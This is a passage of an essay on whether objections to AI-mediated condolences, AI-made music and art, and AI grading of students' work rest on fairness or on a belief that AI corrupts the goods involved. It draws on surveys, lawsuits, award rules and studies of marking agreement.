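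*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) treats the effort of putting a feeling into words as a signal, much as Mankiw treats choosing a gift. This explains the objection to AI-written personal letters better than the objection to AI-written official emails, because students could never have learned much about a dean's grief from an official email.

The staff might have avoided the trouble by leaving out the note, though people do not generally prefer concealment. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people viewed open use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compared the two.

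If people had grown used to official messages written by programs, as they are used to printed sympathy cards, much of the insult would disappear, including Sexton's inference about customers. One reader who commented on the newspaper's story expected people to get used to such messages, and thought it a leap to assume that the signatories did not care just because they had started from ChatGPT's text. Stauffer's charge that nobody could be bothered to reflect would still matter if true, but she would need other evidence for it. The mistake about the number of shootings is some evidence, because anyone who had thought about the event for a minute would have caught it.

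The critics would answer the hired-human test differently. A second reader demanded to know why the office had not asked someone in the English department for a generic note, so he objected to the use of AI. Lu should find such a note no better, since the senders would still not have used their own words. Jackson Davis, another student, said that university administrators always put out statements that "really say nothing", and he called the email a "mask-off moment". The use of AI seems only to have exposed what he already disliked about such statements.

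A fair comparison between ChatGPT and a ghostwriter has to include disclosure in both cases. Administrators often sign statements that someone else drafted, but they don't say so. If the email had ended with a note crediting a public relations firm, students might have been almost as angry. Some of the difference in how students react to ChatGPT and to a ghostwriter may therefore come from whether the help was disclosed.

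These results suggest that most of the students were making a corruption objection, namely that condolences are worth less when the people offering them have not thought about the loss. Several also felt that the office had disregarded them. The college's response partly answered a different complaint. Its dean, Camilla Benbow, told CBS News that the email had missed "the crucial need for personal connection and empathy", but she also stressed that it had bypassed the normal layers of review. Reviewers would have caught the mistake about the shootings but could not have supplied the empathy, and an email edited by several administrators may be even further from anyone's own words. The two deans stepped aside during an inquiry and returned that April, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI deans Nicole Joseph Hasina Mohyuddin reinstated after utilizing ChatGPT* (2023).

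### Asking the public about better machines

Researchers have put rough versions of the performance test to the public. In *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to how well AI works, which should fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which should not. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

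In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each respondent read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI should take over the core tasks, given what it could do at the time. They then answered again, imagining that AI outperformed people and cost much less. Automation had majority support in 30 percent of occupations the first time and 58 percent the second.

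Those are percentages of occupations rather than people. About 25 people rated each occupation, so an occupation could be included in the 58 percent with thirteen people in favour and twelve against. The overall rise is too large to be due to chance, but the result for any single occupation is unreliable.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7 by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, compared with 2.17 for file clerks. About 12 percent of occupations scored clearly above the midpoint of 4.

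The survey does not isolate the effect of performance, because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper. Friis and Riley also did not ask people to suppose that displaced workers were compensated, so some who still objected may have been thinking of the workers. But concern for workers can't explain the pattern of scores, since file clerks need their wages as much as childcare workers do. The occupations that people wanted to protect also tended to be better paid, the opposite of what we would expect if people were concerned for vulnerable workers. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could worsen economic and racial inequality. A government that protected these jobs to preserve the goods they provide might therefore give people a new reason to complain of unfairness.

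People objected much less to AI as an assistant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that 94 percent favoured using current AI to help human workers. Riley adds that people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, studies people who oppose AI outright. The researchers analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI attracted moral language at levels comparable to genetically modified food and vaccines. They also asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art and romantic companions. Opponents were a minority, between 6 and 44 percent, but most of them said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also thought that the amount of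 use made no difference, as Sexton did about the single word, and that their judgement applied to everyone everywhere. People who hold this last view would presumably keep their objection in the changed-meanings test too.

These convictions also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited some participants back, after 75 days in one group and 573 days in the other, to do a task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less.

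Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for the features of a use that lead people to reject it. Each of 589 Americans rated twelve uses from a list of 100. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then said how acceptable it was. The five qualities together predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability across the uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent.

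Responses to two of the uses show concerns that risk and benefit leave out. Using AI to make a dating profile more attractive scored 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 19 percent of people thought it risky, but 84 percent called it dishonest. Creating an AI version of oneself to talk to others after death scored 2.42. Thirty percent called it risky, and 92 percent called it unnatural.

People who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the answers of people who accepted a use with the answers of people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 percent of the variation, which is still a large share, but the drop suggests that general dislike accounted for some of the original figure. The five qualities did not include unfairness, so we cannot use the study to separate fairness objections from the others.

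The researchers also applied something like the hired-human test in advance, dropping uses that would raise the same moral concern without AI, such as academic dishonesty. They kept the dating profile, although one written by a flattering friend could be just as dishonest.

### Why benefits may not change people's minds

Someone who believes a therapist's care is part of what makes therapy good has reason to keep objecting to a machine even if it gets better results, because that care would still be missing. Many of the survey answers fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

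One of these is disgust. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), a study of creative work, linked AI assistance to disgust, guilt and shame, which it calls feelings of "existential ick". Someone who calls a use unnatural may be reporting such a feeling without any view about what the good has lost. A person who feels disgust may also have a corruption objection, but to make one she has to be able to say what is missing. Some people can, such as a participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) who had read a letter of encouragement and explained, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". But only 71 of the 929 written responses in that study mentioned a loss of human touch or sincerity.

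Others may not believe what researchers ask them to imagine. Friis and Riley's respondents were reluctant to automate the work of nuclear reactor operators, even if the AI outperformed the operators. It is hard to name a good that automation would degrade in a reactor's control room. More likely, people doubted that the AI would be safer and did not want to take the risk. A parent who refuses a robot nanny may similarly be thinking of accidents that she was asked to rule out.

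Concern about fairness can also make someone indifferent to benefits. A person who expects the rich to keep human therapists while everyone else gets a program will not change her mind when she hears that the program works well on average. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* does not remove this worry, because a use can be safe and beneficial and still leave some people with less than their fair share.

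The preprint also reports that a single underlying factor best explained how people's moral reactions to the different uses were related, so those who moralized one use tended to moralize the others. This counts against reading every firm opponent as a defender of some particular good, because people who had judged each good separately, as Sandel recommends, might have objected to AI art without minding AI legal tools. But the level of opposition varied a great deal between uses, so people were not simply reacting to the word "AI".

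The other finding is that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. An earlier version of the preprint argues that the results support the idea that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. That may be right, but people may also give practical reasons because they expect strangers to accept them, as the fellows of St Anne's did when they talked about hot water. In either case, a company can't expect to end the opposition by fixing the practical problem.

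Better questions could separate some of these explanations. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025) distinguishes people who weigh costs and benefits from those who think a task is inherently wrong, and it treats fairness and purity as separate moral concerns. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment with about 1,500 Americans on AI judges and autonomous weapons. Participants first choose between a human system and an AI system with equal results. The AI then improves in steps, separately for performance, equal treatment and cost, and the researchers count the people who refuse it at every step. Someone who accepts an AI judge once it treats groups more equally probably had a fairness objection. Someone who never accepts it might have a corruption objection, but might also disbelieve the figures. The registry entry, from May 2026, gives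 no results.

Even a perfect survey would show only what people object to. Majority support for automating an occupation does not prove that nothing of value would be lost, or that the few outright opponents are wrong. Nor is it irrational in itself to hold a view that no benefit could change. Most people would reject slavery however much it increased production. But people have also been immovable in opposing interracial marriage, so firmness is no sign that a view is right. Oldemburgo de Mello, the preprint's first author, grants in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI. Answering that question requires an argument about the particular good.

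### Objections that do not come apart

The tests can mislead when a person has two reasons, each strong enough on its own. Suppose a father opposes robot nannies because poor children would get them while rich children got human nannies, and also because he thinks small children need to be loved by whoever looks after them. If every child had a robot nanny, he would still object, so fairness seems not to be his reason. If the robots could love children but only poor families had to use them, he would still object, so love seems not to be his reason. Both conclusions are wrong. To find his reasons, he has to imagine both changes at once, then undo each one while keeping the other.

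Some tests also require people to imagine a change that would destroy the good. Athletes scored 5.52 on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, but it is unclear what respondents imagined when they pictured AI outperforming an athlete at lower cost. A motorcycle is faster than every sprinter, but nobody thinks it does a sprinter's job better, because the point of a race is to see what people can do. The same difficulty arises when people are asked to imagine a friend who doesn't care about them but is just as good a friend.

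A critic can take this as support for the corruption objection, since she thinks the person is part of the good. But failing to imagine a thing may only reflect a lack of practice. Someone who can't picture a good sermon from a program might change his mind after hearing one, or he might admire the sermon and still want a priest. In the second case, he could say more exactly what he wants from a priest, which he could not have learned from the thought experiment alone.

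## AI-made art

Most of the changes these tests call for are only imagined, but the music company Suno has actually made one. Suno, which generates songs from typed requests, trained its early models on recordings it had copied from the internet without permission. On September 9, 2026, it replaced those models with v6. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno trained v6 from scratch on data licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, along with data on which songs its users preferred.

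People who object to AI music only because of the copying should find v6 much easier to accept than the old models, but those who think a song ought to come from a person have no reason to like it better.

### Who agreed and who got paid

The licences followed lawsuits. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in 2024. Universal settled with Suno's rival Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden* explains how the terms differ. Universal required Udio to keep its songs inside a "walled garden", so that nobody can release them elsewhere. Warner lets Suno's paying users download a limited number of songs each month and put them on streaming services. Both deals address the complaint about training, but only Universal's addresses the concerns of musicians who don't want to compete with the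 results. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when v6 came out. The next day, Universal announced its own AI music platform with the voice company ElevenLabs (Angelo, 2026, *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*).

A licence from a record label does not mean that the musicians agreed or were paid. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the American Federation of Musicians accuses labels owned by Universal and Warner of licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without telling or paying the session players. The union's contract requires payment for any "new use" of a recording. The labels reply that the contract sets no rate for AI, so the union should bargain for one instead of suing. In June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers asked labels and publishers for real consent,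 fair pay and openness about the terms of such deals (AI Musicpreneur, 2026).

The deals have therefore moved much, but not all, of the fairness objection from the AI company to the record label. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, mostly credits v6 to what his team has learned about users' tastes. Suno learned some of that from people choosing between songs made by its older models, so v6 probably still benefits from the copying.

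Image generators raised the same problem earlier. Adobe trained its Firefly generator largely on its own stock image library, and some photographers complained that they had never imagined this use when they uploaded their work.

### Opposition that payment does not reach

Several companies were advertising "ethical" music tools by the time v6 appeared, but *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes a mounting backlash against AI music. The best evidence about the causes of this backlash would come from asking the same musicians about Suno before and after the change. Existing surveys and interviews provide less direct evidence.

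Asking permission would satisfy some artists. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes a largely open-minded group that makes up 41 percent of creative workers. In that group, 86 percent called AI good for their work, but 92 percent opposed training on artists' work without permission. Adobe sells AI tools, and the group leaves out the firmest opponents, but the result still shows that many people who dislike the copying accept the technology.

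About half the artists surveyed in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) said they needed no compensation but cared who profited from their work. The most popular answer, at 23 percent, was that the artist need not profit but for-profit companies should not profit either. This objection is still about fairness, but a licensing fee would not resolve it, while a free model from a public library might.

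A third group would object to any model. One artist interviewed in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) compared training data to the customs of fan art, where tracing another artist's drawing is theft but building on a template that its maker has shared is fine. She thought a model trained with consent would be "more ethical". But participants in the study also felt that generative AI alienates art from the artist, which consent to training would not change. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that most of the 378 professionals they surveyed strongly opposed using generative AI. The respondents also reported fewer job opportunities, so their opposition could rest on any or all of the three grounds.

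The singer SZA's complaints are easier to separate. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) quotes her objecting to AI covers of the singer Olivia Dean, who "can't even collect the streams", and to the "weird, stereotypical struggle music" that AI generates as Black music. Paying Dean would settle the first complaint. The second is about the attitude to Black people that the songs express, and a fully licensed model could still produce the same songs.

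### Expression, achievement and experience

Whether anything is wrong with a song from a fully licensed model depends on what makes songs good. Tolstoy thought that art is a way for people to pass on feelings they have lived through. On this account, however sad a song about heartbreak sounds, it is worse art if it doesn't express heartbreak that someone has felt.

The philosopher Denis Dutton thought of a work of art as a kind of performance, in which someone solves a problem with limited means. To admire it properly, an audience has to know what the artist did. A ship in a bottle is impressive because somebody got it through the neck, and would be much less impressive if a factory had moulded the glass around it. A listener who learns that a program produced a difficult guitar solo in seconds has no guitarist to admire, but may admire the engineers for a different achievement.

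Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, held that a work's value lies in the experience it can give. Two recordings that sound the same offer a listener the same experience, so by his account they are equally good, even if a person made one and a program made the other. Someone who accepts this view can still worry that AI will put musicians out of work, but cannot say that a song is worse because AI made it. The corruption objection therefore succeeds only if expression or achievement is part of what makes art good.

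Both accounts have awkward consequences. A composer who writes a cheerful jingle for a soap she dislikes is not passing on a feeling, so a strict follower of Tolstoy has to think poorly of her work too. Tolstoy would have accepted this, as he also thought poorly of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. And a person can express a good deal through a program. The Mississippi poet Telisha Jones writes lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into rhythm and blues songs by an invented singer, Xania Monet, who has reached the *Billboard* charts. The words are as much Jones's own as any lyricist's, although the generated voice isn't expressing anyone's grief when it breaks on the high note.

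I think the most plausible view is that art can be good in all three ways, in proportions that vary between works. Listeners don't need to know who composed the music in a lift, but a memorial song for a dead friend is mostly expression. If this view is right, AI authorship removes much of the value of some works and almost none of the value of others, so the claim that AI corrupts art is too broad.

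### Benjamin and the camera

Critics of AI art often borrow from the German critic Walter Benjamin's essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (1935–36). Benjamin argued that an original painting has an "aura", which comes from its unique existence in one place and its history. A perfect photograph of the painting has no such history. As copies multiply, people stop treating the work as a singular thing they must travel to see, and the aura withers.

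Benjamin's account of the aura is an early argument that a technology can change a good without damaging any particular object, since a reproduced painting still hangs in its church. But it gives critics of AI less support than they may expect. Benjamin saw a gain as well as a loss in the fading of the aura, because he thought it freed art from its old dependence on ritual and opened it to politics and a mass public. His argument also concerns copies, and a postcard of a Rembrandt reproduces something Rembrandt made, whereas a picture from an image generator may have no particular maker. The objection to AI art is about this missing maker. That is a separate matter from the aura, since a recording by a human band has a maker but no aura in Benjamin's sense.

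Defenders of AI-made art usually reply to critics that people said the same about photography. Baudelaire, reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, called photography a refuge for failed painters and a deadly enemy of art. It became an art anyway, because photographers choose the subject, the light and the moment.

That reply works for some uses of AI. An illustrator who generates a background, repaints half of it and discards forty versions of a face makes the same kind of choices, but someone who types "sad country song" and uploads the first result does not. The history of photography also shows only that one prediction was wrong, not that every machine leaves room for an artist. Users have less to decide as generators get better at filling in what they left out.

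### The same work under two labels

Psychologists have tested how much the maker matters by showing people identical works and changing only the label. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people only AI-generated paintings, labelled at random as human or AI creations. People liked the paintings more, and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth, when they thought a human had made them. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found the same preference in six experiments with 2,965 people, even among those who said they could not tell the two kinds of image apart.

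Porter and Machery (2024) asked non-expert readers to distinguish poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers rated the imitations higher on average, but rated any poem lower if they were told that AI wrote it.

If Beardsley was right, rating a painting lower because it is labelled as AI-made is prejudice, since the label changes nothing about the experience of looking at it. But if part of a painting's value lies in what somebody expressed or achieved, the label is relevant, and people are right to change their rating. The experiments can't decide between these accounts, since both explain the lower ratings.

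Viewers have a reason to find a picture less profound if nobody was trying to say anything with it. They have a weaker case for finding it less beautiful, because its colours and shapes have not changed. Bellaiche and colleagues found that ratings of both profundity and beauty dropped, so prejudice probably played some part, alongside any better reasons.

Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey that asked people to imagine learning that AI alone had created their favourite work of art. More than 62 percent said they would like it less, 32 percent said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5 percent said they would like it more. People may be poor at predicting how they would react to such an unlikely discovery, but it is still striking that almost a third thought the maker would make no difference to a work they loved.

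None of these experiments separates fairness from corruption, because someone who sees the label "AI" may think of stolen training data. A better experiment would use three labels: made by a person, made by an AI trained on copied work, and made by an AI trained on licensed work whose artists were paid. The difference between responses to the two AI labels would measure how much people object to the training. Any remaining difference between responses to the licensed AI and the person would be due to something else.

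### More songs, and more alike

A consequentialist cares more about what happens to music as a whole than about what a song is worth to someone who knows its origin. One worry is that music will become more uniform. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from a chatbot. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was not very creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers as a group with less variety. The study used a single older model and very short stories, so the effect on novels or albums could be larger or smaller.

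In January 2026 the French streaming service Deezer was receiving 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 39 percent of uploads. *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that by October it was receiving about 90,000, or roughly half. *Say No to Suno*, a February 2026 open letter by musicians' groups in The Trichordist, argues that this "slop" dilutes the royalties of the artists whose music went into it.

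The effect on royalties is smaller than those figures suggest. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay each artist according to their share of all streams, so a track that nobody plays takes no money from other artists. Michigan Public reports that AI songs made up less than 3 percent of Deezer's streams in spring 2026, and that most of those streams came from fraudsters using bots. Deezer refuses to pay for the bots' streams. If the share is 3 percent and bots account for 85 percent of it, the highest figure Deezer gave in January, AI songs make up less than half a percent of the streams it pays for. The loss could be greater on services that check for fraud less carefully, and it may fall unevenly. Complete Music Update points out that the major labels can negotiate protection for their own royalties, which would leave independent musicians to bear the loss.

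Lost commissions may matter more than diluted royalties. The visual artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed reported fewer opportunities, as well as stress and pressure from clients and bosses. These are self-reports from people who mostly dislike the technology, and a full account would also include what clients saved and what people like Jones can now make. But licensing training data does not bring back an illustrator's lost clients, so it does not answer this objection or the one from corruption.

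### Rules on platforms and prizes

In January 2026 Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. The ban depends on how a track was made, so it also covers songs from licensed models. In its explanation, quoted in MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*, Bandcamp describes music as part of a human cultural dialogue older than writing, a view close to Tolstoy's. The company also wants fans to support artists "equitably" so that they can keep making music, which is a reason based on fairness and consequences.

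Bess writes in *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform* that Bandcamp reserves the right to remove music merely on suspicion that it is AI-generated. A human musician whose work sounds artificial could lose her income if Bandcamp mistakes it for AI. If the ban is meant to support human musicians, that is a serious drawback.

Limiting a prize to human work needs less justification than banning AI art, because a prize can honour human achievement without implying that everything else is bad. The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which govern the awards in February 2027, state in their section on AI that a Grammy recognises "creative excellence". Only human creators can win. A recording may contain AI material if the human contribution is more than trivial and is relevant to the category. Jones's lyrics could therefore qualify a song for a songwriting award,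 but her invented singer could not qualify it for a performance award. Another rule requires permission for any copyrighted work used in a recording. The Academy thus treats permission and authorship as separate matters, which fits the distinction between fairness and achievement.

The Academy Awards have become stricter about AI. In *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025), the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) requires human-authored screenplays and accepts only acting roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The announcement gives no reason. Consent is a matter of fairness, but requiring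 a human performance goes further, because it would exclude a digital Sidney Poitier even if Poitier had agreed to it.

On December 19, 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA, 2025), which awards the Nebulas, announced that works written entirely by a language model were ineligible and that authors who had used one at any point must disclose it to voters. Within a day, after an outcry, Ristau (2025), in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards*, announced that works written even partly by a language model were also ineligible, and that any use during the writing process would lead to disqualification. Under the earlier rule, voters could have ignored the disclosure if they cared only about the words on the page, or marked the work down if they cared about the author's achievement. The amended rule removed that choice by disqualifying the work.

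Critics quickly objected that the Nebula Awards' ban on LLM use was too rigid. Friedman (2025), in *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*, quotes the writer Jason Sanford's fear of a "witch hunt". Guidance from February 2026, in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026), keeps the ban but allows spellcheckers and database searches. It forbids authors to have a model draft, summarise or restyle any text. It does not clearly settle whether a writer may ask a chatbot for plot ideas, which the ban seems to forbid. SFWA relies on authors to follow these rules in good faith.

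SFWA bases the rule on its wish to honour "human creation", a reason that would apply equally to a licensed model. But its president, Kate Ristau, also wrote in SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) that members' work was being "stolen, plagiarized, and degraded". The charge of theft is a complaint about fairness, and the charge of degradation may be one about corruption. If writers were paid, SFWA would have to decide how much of its opposition had depended on the theft.

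### The human author in copyright law

American copyright law also requires a human author, but for different reasons. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the ruling stands, but the Court could still take up the question later.

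The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and can pass to the author's heirs. A program has no lifespan or heirs. The trial judge had added that a machine needs no incentive to create. Neither reason implies that Thaler's picture is worse than a painting, so the case doesn't support the corruption objection, although critics and admirers of the ruling sometimes treat it as a verdict on AI art.

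*Thaler* was an easy case because the plaintiff claimed that no human had made the picture. In a January 2025 report on people who work with a program, the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts does not, with current tools, give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, but that people can own what they add, alter or arrange themselves. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1884 to protect a photograph of Oscar Wilde, because the photographer had posed him, chosen his costume and arranged the light. Jason Allen, who says he wrote more than 600 prompts to produce a prize-winning image, sued after the Office refused to register it. He has a better claim than Thaler to have achieved something, but copyright depends on his control over the picture rather than his effort.

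The rule makes purely AI-generated work less profitable, since anyone may copy it, but it doesn't forbid anyone to make or sell AI art. Jones owns her lyrics, but if Suno alone supplied the melody, another singer could probably put new words to it without paying her.

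## AI grading of students' work

In Sandel's story, the student who tipped Christopher Hill probably meant to thank him, but Hill could complain of being treated like a waiter. A student who spends a week on an essay and gets a mark from a program may similarly complain that her teacher has treated her thinking as paperwork.

Adam Smith would have asked how well teachers did the job before AI. He thought fixed salaries made university teachers lazy, and he wrote that most Oxford professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". High regard for the profession did not ensure that students were taught. The same comparison applies to fairness, since AI may grade students' work more fairly than their teachers do now.

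### Three things a grade does

A grade can rank students, so that a university with 100 places can choose among 300 applicants. It can certify that a student has reached a standard, such as knowing enough chemistry to start a nursing course. It can also give the student a response to her work, by telling her what somebody thought of her reasoning. A driving test certifies people without ranking them, because it only matters whether they pass, and a teacher's note on a draft responds to the student without doing either.

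The corruption objection is weak against a machine that ranks or certifies accurately. If a program puts the 300 applicants in the right order, the university has everything it wanted from a ranking, much as a patient gets everything he needs from a well-matched kidney. Computers have marked multiple-choice tests for decades, and few people mind. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that such a test needs expert judgement to write the questions and the answer key, after which a person or machine can mark it just by reading the ticks. With a long essay, the marker has to judge quality while reading.

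Williamson draws on an account of academic judgement as thinking about the product of someone else's thinking. On this account, a program that doesn't think can't exercise academic judgement, even if its marks match an examiner's exactly. Its marks could still be good enough for ranking and certifying students, and Williamson notes that established methods of validating automated marking don't require human-like understanding. The account matters more when a grade is meant as a reply to the student's argument, because that reply should come from someone who has followed the argument.

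Students get almost no response to their work in public exams. A candidate for A-levels, the exams that English students usually take at 18, writes for an examiner she will never meet and gets a letter grade. Williamson thinks students still have a "legitimate expectation" that an expert who understands their work will mark it. That is a good reason not to change the system without warning. But the expectation comes largely from established practice, which could change with proper notice. A student who would object even then has to explain what she loses if no person reads her script, given that no examiner would have replied to it.

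### How consistently people mark

In 2018, Ofqual estimated how often students received the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them. The figure was about 96 percent for mathematics but only 52 percent for a combined qualification in English language and literature. Most of the other students were only one grade out, but losing one grade can mean losing a university place.

The examiners weren't necessarily careless. Williamson points out that an essay can have a range of legitimate marks, and that exam boards don't have time to mark every script twice. Schools Week reported that 70,000 markers dealt with 15 million scripts in one year, an average of more than 200 each.

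Two students who write equally good essays can get different grades because different people marked them. They can complain that this is unfair, and a program that gave both essays the same mark would remove the grounds for that complaint. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes this case for AI, citing fatigue, inconsistency and drift in markers' standards. The association promotes assessment technology, but exam boards recognise the same problems and train and monitor their markers because of them. However, Williamson warns that a language model can give the same essay different marks on different occasions, and that a company may update its model without telling anyone.

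People may also mind inconsistency less than the association supposes. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observes that the public tolerates random errors in marking more readily than bias. He thinks this is because societies adopted exams to stop people from getting ahead through bribery and family connections. Bias defeats that purpose, but random error doesn't favour anyone in particular. Newton suggests, slightly ironically, that random error is "almost fair by definition". But if an exam board could cheaply reduce random error and chose not to, students who lost out would have good reason to complain.

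### How language models compare

Researchers often measure agreement between a model and human markers with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It equals 1 if the two give every essay the same mark, and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It squares each disagreement, so a two-mark difference on one essay counts as much as a one-mark difference on four. A common minimum for using automated scores in real exams is 0.70, which means the total squared disagreement is 30 percent of what chance would produce.

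*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies, in which kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Agreement varied a lot even within single studies, and it was higher when researchers gave the model a detailed marking guide and sample essays. Many of the studies used models that are now well out of date. But *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested current open-weight models, which anyone can download, without showing them any marked examples. None reached an agreement of 0.70, and larger or more expensive models did not reliably agree better with human raters.

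Other recent results are more favourable. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and fast model, agreed closely with human graders. When the researchers checked the few papers on which the two differed sharply, they found that sometimes the model was right and the human grader had made a clerical error. But that work included proofs, and markers can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether an essay is good. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A university therefore can't assume that a program will work as well for its own students as it did elsewhere.

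The kind of error also matters. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* notes that models tend to bunch their marks in the middle more than teachers do. Suppose three essays deserve 4, 10 and 16 marks out of 20, and a program gives them 8, 10 and 12. This doesn't affect a university that wants only a ranking, because the order is right. But if the pass mark is 7 and a distinction requires 15, the program has passed a student who should have failed and denied another her distinction.

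None of these agreement rates can show that a model marks better than people do. If one examiner gives an essay the wrong mark and the model gives it the right one, the disagreement lowers the model's agreement rate. A fairer test would compare both the model's marks and a single examiner's marks with the average mark of a panel of experts.

### Gaps between groups

Lower marks for late learners of English would not be enough to support a parent's complaint that marking software penalises them. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) discusses essays from TOEFL, an English test for people applying to universities abroad. Differences in average scores between speakers of different first languages partly reflect real differences in how well they write English. To find bias, researchers have to check whether the model's scores differ from human markers'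 scores more for some groups than for others.

That study describes a 2025 test in which Liu, Qi and Lu used a version of GPT-3.5 to score essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, with 220 essays from each group. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was largest for the German speakers. A Chinese applicant might therefore have scored higher with the model than with a human rater and still have lost ground to a German competitor.

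Williamson also reports a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang, who found differences in how GPT-4o scored essays by writers from different racial and ethnic groups. They concluded that the model was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, but they couldn't tell which features of the essays caused the differences.

Newer models may do better or worse, but bias in a grading program will still be more serious than the same bias in one examiner, because it affects every script the program marks and not just the few hundred that one examiner would mark. Similarly, a biased hiring program can shut an applicant out of every firm that uses it.

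Bias is also easier to find in a program than in human examiners. An exam board can submit the same essay thousands of times, changing only the phrases that suggest the writer's first language, and see whether the marks change. It can't do that with 70,000 examiners, so nobody knows how biased they are. The program is the fairer choice if it has passed such tests and marks more consistently than the examiners it would replace.

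### The A-level formula of 2020

When the pandemic led the British government to cancel exams in 2020, Ofqual asked schools in England to estimate each student's grade and to rank their students in each subject. It then adjusted the grades with a formula that relied mainly on the rankings, the school's results over the previous three years and the students' earlier exam results. On August 13, students learned that the formula had lowered 39.1 percent of the A-level grades their teachers had estimated and raised about 2 percent. They protested in the streets, and four days later the government let every student keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's.

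Ofqual's formula wasn't AI, and it didn't mark anyone's work. Much of the outrage was about unfair results. A strong student at a school with a poor record could lose a grade because of how earlier students had done. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives. But it is harder to argue that lowering grades was unjust in itself, because teachers had been generous. After the government reversed its decision, about 38 percent of grades were A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019.

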